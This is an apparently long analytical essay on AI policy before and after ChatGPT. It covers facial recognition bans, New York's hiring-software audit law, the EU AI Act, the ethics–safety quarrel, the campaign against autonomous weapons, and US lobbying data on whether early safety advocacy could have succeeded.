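Governments were making rules for AI before ChatGPT. The academics, civil rights lawyers and digital rights groups who pressed for them mostly worked on AI ethics, meaning present harms such as bias, surveillance and unaccountable automated decisions. Campos and Schiff think these advocates were unusually successful for people campaigning about a new technology, since nearly all government AI strategies came to include long sections on ethics. But a government gives up very little by adding a section to a strategy, so binding rules are a better test of what the advocates achieved.

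### Facial recognition

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. About 80% of the faces in one standard test collection, and 86% in another, had lighter skin, so they put together a balanced collection and sorted the faces using a scale that dermatologists use for skin type. On this collection, the programs' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

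In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. In *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, Mehrotra (2019) traces the ordinance to a policy review that began with the false arrest of Denise Green. Microsoft, which sold a facial recognition service, had joined civil rights groups in calling for regulation, according to the World Economic Forum (2019).

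Boston's council voted unanimously for a similar ban in June 2020. GBH's *Boston Lawmakers Vote To Ban Use Of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) cited the 35% error rate, and one of the sponsors cited the recent wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan. Police had arrested him in front of his wife and two young daughters, according to the ACLU's *Boston Bans Face Recognition Surveillance* (2020). The teachers' union, Muslim and immigrant student groups, MIT researchers and Buolamwini's own organization, the Algorithmic Justice League, backed the ban at a four-hour hearing described in Privacy SOS's *Overwhelming Support For Banning Face Surveillance In Boston*. The police had little to lose, since their commissioner said his officers didn't use the technology and thought it unreliable.

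*Gender Shades* measured how well software guesses gender, but police use software that matches a face to a name, so the study was only indirect evidence about wrongful arrests. Arguments based on error rates also weaken as the software improves. By 2022, tests by one federal agency showed large gains in accuracy, though another still found that major tools failed more often on African Americans.

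About two dozen state and local governments restricted facial recognition from 2019 through 2021, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). The campaign stalled in 2022, and Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted no new city bans that year or in the first part of 2023. Some cities repealed theirs. Virginia had banned local police from using the technology, with little input from the companies that make the software. A year later the companies' lobbyists came prepared, and the state replaced the ban with a rule that tools must score at least 98% in a federal accuracy test.

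Virginia's new law still barred real-time surveillance and made misuse a crime. New Orleans also kept some limits when it repealed its ban in 2022, after homicide reports had risen 67% in two years. But the police may not have obeyed those limits. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, cites emails showing that in November 2025 officers were still sending suspects' photographs to a private network of live cameras. Stanley works for the ACLU, which campaigns against the technology, but the emails came from the police department's records.

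### Hiring tools, federal agencies and the European draft

Campaigners had less success in Congress. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which senators introduced in April 2019, would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to make companies check their automated decision systems for bias, inaccuracy, and privacy and security risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Algorithmic Accountability Act Reflects Growing Interest in Regulation of AI* (2019). Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2022, 2023 and 2025. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists the latest version as pending in a Senate committee.

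New York City did pass a law on hiring software, *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (New York City Council, 2021). The council approved it on 10 November 2021, and the mayor neither signed nor vetoed it. Since July 2023, employers who use certain software to screen applicants have had to get a yearly outside audit of it for race and sex bias, publish the results, and tell applicants about the software. The law doesn't forbid using biased software.

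The first proposal covered most hiring software, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The final version applies only where software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs does. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked up 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether the other employers were breaking the law or whether it didn't apply to them.

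Enforcement was also weak. The city reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems among the same 32, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department in charge.

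The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. It set out five principles, including protection from discrimination by algorithms. But it was only a white paper, and its first page stated that it "is non-binding and does not constitute US government policy", as Arnold & Porter's *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) noted.

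The Blueprint still influenced binding rules. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces its ideas into a March 2024 memo from the White House budget office. The memo required federal agencies to take minimum precautions with AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using it. In April 2025, President Trump's budget office replaced it with a memo that gave less weight to bias but kept the requirement to comply or stop.

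Friedler helped write the Blueprint, so she has a reason to emphasize its influence. Congress had also ordered the budget office in 2020 to issue guidance on AI, including on bias, so some such memo would probably have appeared without the Blueprint. The Blueprint did influence some of the memo's content. Congress gave its order two years before ChatGPT, which is evidence that legislators would act on AI when few voters were thinking about it.

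The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 was the most ambitious of these measures. It proposed to ban a few uses of AI and impose duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software for hiring, education, credit and policing. The Act came into force in August 2024, but in July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new date for the listed uses as 2 December 2027, more than six years after the draft.

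| Measure | Date | Binding? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and state limits on facial recognition | 2019–2021 | Yes, mostly on police and other public bodies | Some repealed or weakened |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | First introduced 2019 | No | Still in committee after three more attempts |
| New York's hiring-tool law | Passed 2021, applied from 2023 | Yes, on employers | Few published audits, weak enforcement |
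| EU AI Act | Draft 2021, in force 2024 | Yes, on developers and users | Most high-risk duties postponed |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | 2022 | No | Influenced binding rules for federal agencies |

### What the ethics advocates had to work with

This record refutes the broad claim that nobody would have listened to AI advocates before ChatGPT. Councils passed bans when Americans ranked AI near the bottom of a list of global threats. The public did pay attention to policing, and the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 gave the campaign momentum. But San Francisco had voted a year earlier, and hiring software never drew mass protests.

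It is much weaker evidence that officials would have acted on warnings about future systems, which had no victims like Robert Williams.

Ethics advocates could also build on existing law. New York's audits use the federal employment regulator's categories for race and sex. As a rule of thumb, American regulators look more closely for hiring discrimination if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. If software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7, low enough to raise suspicion. The New York law doesn't set that threshold, but auditors and employers knew how to interpret the ratio. Someone drafting a law on AGI in 2018 had no comparable measure of how close a system was to getting out of control.

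Most of these rules also bind organizations that use AI rather than companies that develop it, though the European Act is the main exception. A city can tell its own police what not to buy. New York put the duty to audit on employers because they were within its jurisdiction and many software vendors weren't. Safety advocates worried about what a company might build. A city council could do very little about that, so safety advocates couldn't have copied the local campaigns directly.

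The safety community could have copied parts of these measures, such as the requirements for outside audits and public disclosure. Boston acted before its police had started using facial recognition. Kade Crockford of the ACLU urged the state to follow and "put the policy horse before the technology cart", which is close to the safety community's own argument. But the council could already point to a wrongful arrest in another state.

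Sympathetic victims may also help a rule survive. Trump's December 2025 executive order attacked state laws on algorithmic discrimination but explicitly spared child safety protections, according to ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). The European law that delayed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Rules against a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone would have had less of this protection.

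### Who defined the problem

While the safety community mostly stayed out of lawmaking, others decided what officials would count as risky AI. The European draft and the American memos mainly sort AI by use. Software that decides who gets a job counts as risky however simple it is, and the memos state that no system is too simple to be covered. Sorting by use makes sense if the danger is an unfair decision about a person, but it works badly for a general-purpose model whose danger depends on what it can do, whatever its owner says it is for.

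The Future of Life Institute's Brussels team started work a month after the Commission published its draft, so it had to fit general-purpose systems into a bill designed around particular uses. If the team had started two years earlier, it might have influenced the draft. But the EU eventually added duties for general-purpose models, so starting late seems to have used up effort and goodwill rather than prevented the rule.

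It is less clear that the absence of safety advocates explains why officials defined AI policy around existing systems. Officials who heard from safety researchers in 2016 still put those systems first, largely because AI scientists told them that AGI was decades away. A few more lobbyists wouldn't have changed what those scientists thought. The lobbyists might have secured a clause on testing very capable models, but they probably wouldn't have changed officials' idea of what AI policy was for.

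### The quarrel of 2023

Some ethics researchers objected strongly when the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news in 2023. Their case begins with harms that have already happened. In *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025), Human Rights Watch lists deaths, wrongful imprisonment and mistaken firings, and complains that the companies responsible are seldom held to account. Many of these critics don't think more accurate software would settle the matter. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington who sees the problem as the people using the technology, compared Virginia's accuracy rule to "trying to solve police brutality by checking the gun isn't racist".

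People who think this way have a reason to distrust warnings about runaway machines, because such warnings can make AI sound like the culprit and the companies sound like experts on containing it. Campos and Schiff report that some on the ethics side called safety concerns overblown, pseudoscientific and a distraction from bias and privacy. Some on the safety side said the risks they worked on were far greater than those problems, which was unlikely to persuade people who had spent years working on bias and privacy.

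Some ethics advocates also had a personal grievance. Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades*, after asking her not to publish a paper on the problems of large language models. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, some of Gebru's supporters asked why he hadn't spoken up for her two years earlier. Gebru had since founded a research institute, and in 2022 she hoped to start a "Slow AI" movement. Yet she and other prominent ethics researchers who wanted AI development to slow down severely criticized the pause letter because it emphasized extinction.

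The timing is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction stalled the ethics agenda. The wave of city bans ended in 2021, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act had failed in 2019 and been reintroduced before ChatGPT's release. Biden's 2023 executive order served both agendas, since it also required the budget office to write its rules on rights and safety. Extinction warnings may still have drawn press coverage or research money away from present harms.

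The quarrel probably hurt the safety community less than it might have, since governments still signed the Bletchley declaration that November. But it lost the community potential allies. Campos and Schiff find it paradoxical that the safety community got on well with the AI industry but "largely failed" to form coalitions with ethics groups, whose goals were arguably closer to its own. Leicht noted in the essay for Tech Policy Press that civil society groups later joined in criticizing safety proposals as regulatory capture.

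Earlier advocacy might have prevented some of this. If safety organizations had spent 2019 helping to pass rules on hiring software, ethics groups would have had more reason to trust them in 2023. But such alliances also had drawbacks, as Leicht's account of Brussels shows.

The ethics groups' work arguably helped the safety community even without an alliance. In Brussels, safety advocates could amend a bill that was already moving, which is much easier than persuading the EU to start one. *Summary of the AI Bill of Rights and Policy Implications*, a safety-minded post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the Blueprint to judge which proposals might make headway in Washington. New York's law created work for companies that audit algorithms, and showed what can go wrong when those subject to an audit requirement decide whether it applies to them. A law requiring safety audits of AI developers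 could fail in the same way.

### Proposals to work together

Several researchers had tried to prevent the quarrel. In a 2020 paper summarized by Campos and Schiff, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that sorting people into "short-term" and "long-term" camps exaggerated their differences. They proposed asking four separate questions: which AI capabilities someone studies, whether the effects are present or future, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. For instance, someone who studies surveillance by today's software because it could make a dictatorship permanent is concerned with a present technology and an extreme outcome, and fits neither camp neatly.

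In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested practical joint projects for the two camps, such as studying which policy tools would help both or protecting public debate from AI-driven manipulation. In 2023, after the quarrel broke out, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher warned that continuing it could leave both kinds of risk unmanaged.

These proposals seem to have had little effect on the camps as a whole. The closest thing to the cooperation they described was the October 2022 letter on general-purpose AI, which digital rights groups signed alongside the Future of Life Institute. It addressed one clause of one bill, and the signatories didn't have to agree on whether AI might cause extinction.

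## What the campaign against autonomous weapons achieved

In 2013, a coalition of charities began a public campaign against autonomous weapons. It had much of what critics wish the AI safety community had built: a simple message, professional advocates, a specific request and hundreds of allied organizations. Since nobody ran an early public campaign about AGI, this one is the closest thing to a real trial of early advocacy about a future danger from AI. Thirteen years later, there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons.

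A lethal autonomous weapon uses sensor data to choose and attack targets without a person making the decision. A remotely piloted drone doesn't count, because the pilot decides what to hit. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself arguably does, and navies have had such guns for decades. Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) acknowledges that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but with narrow limits on what they attack, where and for how long. The campaigners worried mainly about machines that would hunt people without meaningful human control.

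### Two letters and a film

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons. The next April, Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Some of them had campaigned to ban weapons before, and Jody Williams, one of the campaign's best-known supporters, had won the Nobel Peace Prize for helping to ban landmines.

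By November 2013, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. The convention is a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. Talks began in Geneva in May 2014, about a year after the campaign launched. That is quick for diplomacy, and it is evidence against the idea that governments won't discuss a danger from AI until it has arrived.

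Thousands of AI researchers joined the campaign by signing an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2015. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. It predicted that such weapons would be feasible within years rather than decades and cheap enough to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It also appealed to researchers' self-interest by warning that the weapons could turn the public against AI in general.

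In August 2017, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies, including Musk, signed a second letter. Toby Walsh organized it, a month after he had called Musk's speech to the governors alarmist. The founders urged the Geneva delegates to find a way to prevent an arms race, but didn't explicitly ask for a ban.

That November, Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released a short film, *Slaughterbots*, and also showed it at the Geneva talks. In it, a salesman demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognizes a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. The film drew millions of views. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, objected in *IEEE Spectrum* magazine that the plot depended on governments mass-producing such drones and nobody developing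 a defense. Russell and colleagues published a rebuttal in the same magazine.

### Large majorities in New York

Meanwhile, the Geneva talks moved slowly. A formal group of government experts first met in November 2017, and in 2019 the convention's members adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles. The principles affirmed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. At the convention's review conference in 2021, many countries wanted to negotiate a treaty, but the conference agreed only to continue the talks.

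Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. The first resolution passed in committee in November 2023 with 164 states in favor, five against and eight abstaining, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The full Assembly has since adopted three resolutions. The first two results below come from Human Rights Watch, and the third comes from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

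| Vote in the full Assembly | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 91% |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 90% |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 93% |

Stop Killer Robots reported that 163 states supported the next resolution, in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The total rose mainly because more countries voted, while the share in favor has stayed at about nine in ten from the start. Human Rights Watch nevertheless described support as growing after the 2024 vote.

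In the 2024 resolution, states agreed only to hold informal consultations in New York. Human Rights Watch blames this on a few countries, notably the United States, which vigorously opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations. The United States neither voted against the weaker resolution nor abstained, so the large majorities are weak evidence of how many governments would accept limits on their own weapons.

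In the 2023 committee vote, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted no, while the abstainers included China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, according to Computer Weekly. When the full Assembly voted in December 2024, Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states also abstained. Ukraine was at war with Russia, and the others had reason to fear one. Campaigners started before most of these governments felt they needed autonomous weapons, but didn't secure a treaty before the governments' views changed.

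### How the 2026 conference ended

The Geneva convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to Human Rights Watch, India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this rule to block treaty negotiations.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, and the convention's next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

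Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal weakened over five days:

- On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda.
- By Thursday evening, delegates had put the important words in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Someone had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand.
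- At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but left open whether the result would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of this account rests on what delegates said in the corridors. But Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

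The treaty's supporters had a large majority but little power, because they needed an agreement and Russia could accept having none. Each round of bargaining therefore moved the text towards Russia's position. Deciding by consensus also lets a reluctant country stay quiet while another objects. In Løvold's account, Russia raised the objections in the final hours, but the weaker text also suited the United States.

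Public opinion made little difference. In a 2018 Ipsos poll that the campaign commissioned, 61% of people across 26 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons, and majorities in the United States and Russia did too. But the convention's procedure gave that majority no influence over a government that ignored it, and few voters anywhere choose a government on this issue.

As of December 2026, nobody is negotiating a binding treaty in Geneva. The expert group's 2023 mandate, which Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes, was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". After three years of talks, its mandate for 2027 and 2028 is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether that instrument should be binding.

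Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement" but also said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. Max Tegmark complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year". His count is about right, though it includes several years before these weapons were in the news.

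The consensus rule can't be the whole explanation, though. In 1995, under the same rule, the convention's members banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had made much use of them. The Pentagon had dropped its opposition by then. A preemptive ban seems possible under consensus only when the strongest armies don't much want the weapon.

Løvold thinks countries that want binding rules will now have to seek them elsewhere. Campaigners took this route with landmines, and in 1997 governments dissatisfied with the Geneva convention agreed on a separate ban, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave out the countries most likely to build such weapons, though it might still make them harder to sell or defend in public. Even that effect can fade, as it did when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all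 abstained in the 2024 UN vote on autonomous weapons, announced in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

### Attention, vocabulary and national policy

The campaign's clearest success was getting attention. Guterres and Pope Leo XIV have both taken up the cause, and by 2024 the campaign had more than 250 member organizations in 70 countries. By comparison, the head of CeSIA counted roughly 45 organizations in non-technical AI safety work. This is evidence against the view that AI safety mainly lacks allies, because the campaign had several times as many and still couldn't get the word "negotiate" into a text.

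The campaign also got governments talking well before autonomous weapons were common. How common they are now depends on the definition. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon and elsewhere. According to activists cited by ABC News, drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but have not been widely rolled out. Many of the drones in these wars still have human pilots, which may explain much of the difference between the two reports. If only drones that can strike independently count, the talks began more than twelve years before widespread use.

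The campaign's second result was a shared vocabulary. Article 36, a small British disarmament group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the Red Cross now uses it in its call for binding rules. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Løvold calls the expert group's September report heavily watered down. But support for the group's draft as a basis for negotiations had grown from 42 countries a year earlier to more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research.

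This is useful even without a treaty, because the arguments over definitions took twelve years and a later negotiation can build on them. Advocates who want an international agreement on superintelligence will also have to define it. They could have started in 2016 without waiting for the public to care, although a definition written then might have fit the systems of 2026 badly.

The campaign's influence on national policy is harder to establish. The Pentagon ordered in November 2012 that its autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", five months before the campaign's launch, so the campaign can't take credit for the original policy. Belgium's parliament passed a resolution in favor of a ban in 2018. The same year, China said it supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development, and it defined them so narrowly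 that the ban would have covered very little.

Researchers got a faster result when they pressured an employer. In April 2018 Walsh and more than 50 colleagues announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with an arms manufacturer. Within days the university's president promised that it would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control, and the researchers ended the boycott. The university may never have planned to develop such weapons. Still, KAIST needed the goodwill of AI researchers, which gave them leverage that they don't have over the Russian army.

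The last kind of result, binding international law, is the one the campaign was for, and there it has achieved nothing so far.

### The researchers' reputations

Defenders of restraint feared that AI safety researchers would lose their credibility if they campaigned publicly. The well-known people who campaigned against autonomous weapons don't seem to have lost much of theirs. Reporters kept turning to Walsh as a sober voice on AI. Russell made a film that a leading expert dismissed as far-fetched, but senators still invited him to testify in 2023. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, signed the 2015 letter and shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

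The letter's other signatories included Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who both mocked Musk's warnings about superintelligence in 2017. They evidently saw no conflict between the two positions. Signing was fairly safe for researchers because it didn't require them to believe anything unusual about the future of AI.

There was some ridicule, such as the campaigners' nomination for ITIF's Luddite Award, but they lost to the people who warned about superintelligence.

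Nobody seems to have surveyed less famous signatories. A tenured, well-known professor risks little by annoying the Pentagon, but a young researcher who depends on military grants might have lost funding without anyone hearing about it. The letters also asked to restrict armies, whereas a campaign about AGI would have asked to restrict the signatories' own work. The episode shows that AI researchers would publicly support a ban on one use of their technology, but not how they would have reacted to a licensing law for their laboratories, which is closer to what Karnofsky was worried about.

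The campaign also didn't raise an obvious false alarm. A UN panel reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made drone might have attacked fighters in Libya in 2020 without an operator controlling it. If it did, the prediction that such weapons were "years, not decades" away came true within five years. The mass killings depicted in *Slaughterbots* haven't happened.

### How far the comparison goes

Defenders of restraint can point to this campaign as evidence that an early start isn't enough, since it faced opposition almost from the beginning. In 2015 the British government rejected a ban because it thought existing law already dealt with these weapons, and Russia made much the same argument in 2026. If a policy is easiest to influence before opponents organize, the campaigners had either missed that opportunity by 2015 or never had it.

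Critics can reply that the campaign chose almost the hardest possible target. It asked governments to limit their own armies, in a forum where each had a veto. A law on AI companies needs only a majority in a legislature, and companies have to obey it if they want to do business in that jurisdiction. The EU doesn't need unanimity for such laws, and it finished the AI Act a little over three years after publishing the draft. San Francisco didn't need other cities' permission to ban its police from using facial recognition.

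That reply works for people who wanted audits, reporting rules or whistleblower protection. It doesn't help those who think only a worldwide halt to superintelligence would be enough, because a halt would need the agreement of the United States and China, and both might regard the technology as a military advantage. For advocates of a halt, the weapons talks in Geneva are a close and discouraging comparison, though they might at least learn from them to avoid forums that require consensus.

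The campaign's early years may also prove useful later. If the expert group produces a binding protocol in 2028, much of its text will come from work that states did while most of them had no such weapons. If the campaign had begun only in 2023, it would have had to recruit allies and settle definitions during the war in Ukraine, when several European governments were becoming less willing to give up any weapon.

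## Whether a cheap window existed before industry lobbying grew

Critics of restraint assume that advocates could have influenced AI policy with few resources before companies organized against them. American lobbying records allow a rough test of this, because organizations that lobby the federal government generally must report quarterly on the subjects they raised.

### Counting lobbyists

The consumer group Public Citizen has searched these reports twice. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, looked for mentions of AI, self-driving vehicles and data centers. They found 1,311 people lobbying on these subjects in 2020 and 1,332 in 2022. The number jumped to 2,210 in 2023 and reached 3,570 in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. An earlier search by Cheng and Tanglis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, also counted the organizations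 that hired AI lobbyists.

OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, found that 158 organizations lobbied on AI in 2022 and 451 did in 2023, according to Henshall's *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (2024). Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) reports that the number rose to 648 in 2024.

| Year | People lobbying on AI | Share of all federal lobbyists | Organizations (Public Citizen, 2024 search) | Organizations (OpenSecrets) |
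|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | – | 270 | – |
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 297 | – |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 262 | – |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 272 | 158 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 566 | 451 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | – | 648 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | – | – |

The totals differ mainly because the searches used different terms. OpenSecrets searched only for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*, while Cheng and Tanglis also searched for "autonomous" and "facial recognition". The totals also depend on whether people or hirings are counted, since a lobbyist hired by five companies can count as one person or five hirings. Tanglis and O'Grady count 1,672 hirings in 2022 and 6,110 in 2025, a much steeper rise than in the number of people.

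All the counts rise sharply in 2023, and both of Public Citizen's are roughly flat for the three years before. But none of them shows a time when industry was absent. Even in 2020, more than 1,300 people were lobbying on AI in some form, whereas the Future of Life Institute's lobbying records list three. Many of the 1,300 worked on driverless cars or other narrow products and had probably never thought about AGI, but their employers could still have sent them to fight a bill on it.

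The largest companies also had plenty of lobbying power before they used it on AI. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2022, according to Fortune (2023). They spent $55.5 million in the first nine months of 2023, according to OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall*. That is a yearly rate of about $74 million, or 7% more, while the number of organizations lobbying on AI nearly tripled that year. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238, but the total number of federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036. Much of the surge seems to have come from existing lobbyists adding AI to the subjects they covered.

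The critics' best evidence in these records is that two of the companies closest to building AGI, which a law on advanced AI would most affect, had hardly started lobbying when ChatGPT came out. Anthropic began lobbying the federal government only in 2023. It spent $210,000 in nine months, asking for more money for the federal standards agency and for a bill to give researchers shared computing resources. OpenAI reported no lobbying in those months. However, DeepMind belonged to Google, and OpenAI had Microsoft as a major investor, so both had powerful backers.

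### What the filings leave out

A lobbying filing shows that somebody raised AI, but not how much they cared or what they wanted. Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant* cites a late 2024 report in which a lobbying firm disclosed $60,000 from Microsoft and listed subjects including AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance, antitrust and patents. The report doesn't show whether AI took up most of the meetings or one sentence. For the same reason, nobody can say exactly how much companies spend on AI lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) puts lobbyists' earnings from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025, but filings like the one for Microsoft give little basis for dividing a fee among subjects.

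Keyword searches also miss people. A data center lobbyist who wrote only "energy infrastructure" wouldn't appear in Public Citizen's totals, and neither would a think tank fellow, a friendly professor or an executive who dines with a minister. On the community's side, the searches also miss the Horizon fellows who work in congressional offices.

In 2023, industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. This shows how far behind advocates were that year, but not whether the gap was smaller in 2019.

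Public Citizen wants AI regulated and argues that corporate lobbyists have "effectively throttled" federal rules. It has shown that companies and their trade groups did 82% of the lobbyist hiring in 2025, but not that Congress would have acted without them. Congress often fails to pass bills that face much less opposition.

### Who gains when the public isn't watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that low public attention helps business, whereas the idea of a cheap window assumes that it helps advocates. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper 2011) examines the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the public rarely follows the rules that govern it, so political parties mostly stay out. The managers then get the rules they want, with the help of skilled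 lobbyists and deferential legislators. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) adds that groups with less money can win on issues where they attract public attention.

If this applies to AI, the years before ChatGPT favored the companies. The public wasn't watching, and legislators who knew little about AI would have asked companies such as Google to explain it.

Legislators still wanted outsiders to explain AI to them after it became famous. *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, a 2024 Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes a software lobbyist who describes "pushing on an open door" because members want someone to teach them about AI. Tegmark compares an academic's position to explaining something to a person in the front row of a heavy metal concert. This fits Culpepper's theory if what matters is whether voters follow a particular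 bill, and few did. Members of Congress introduced at least 48 AI bills in 2023, and neither chamber had voted on any by the end of the year.

Some exceptions to the theory support the critics. Culpepper cites research showing that powerful Danish unions also benefit from quiet deals, and notes that businesses lose some of their advantage when they disagree with one another. Legislators also defer to experts who don't work for companies. Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, told the Associated Press that answering technical questions builds trust because "you are not asking them to support X bill". AI safety researchers could have done much more of this in 2018. But they lacked the members and bargaining power that Danish unions can fall back on if a quiet deal fails.

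In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht is more hopeful about quiet deals. Leicht argues that once an issue draws wide public attention, politicians attach it to whatever already angers their voters, and careful drafting suffers. Rules that need precision do better with less attention. But Leicht expects industry to compromise partly because it fears harsher, populist rules later, and because supporters of regulation now have well-funded organizations in Washington. In 2018, companies had little populist anger about AI to fear, and those organizations were small or didn't exist. Leicht's argument may be good advice for 2026, but it doesn't show that a quiet campaign would have worked in 2018.

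### Ready proposals and early mistakes

John Kingdon, another political scientist, developed the standard account of policy windows in the 1980s. He argued that problems, proposals and political will develop mostly separately, and that when they coincide, the window often closes before anyone can write a new proposal. Someone therefore needs to have a proposal ready and recognize when the window is open.

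In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) applied this to catastrophic AI risk four years before most of the community took up lobbying. They complained that researchers had asked which policies governments should adopt but rarely how governments adopt them. They wrote that an issue becomes a policy problem only if the public finds it intolerable, thinks government can do something about it, and accepts that government should. Before ChatGPT, the public clearly did not find the risk of extinction from AI intolerable. Uuk later joined the Future of Life Institute's team in Brussels.

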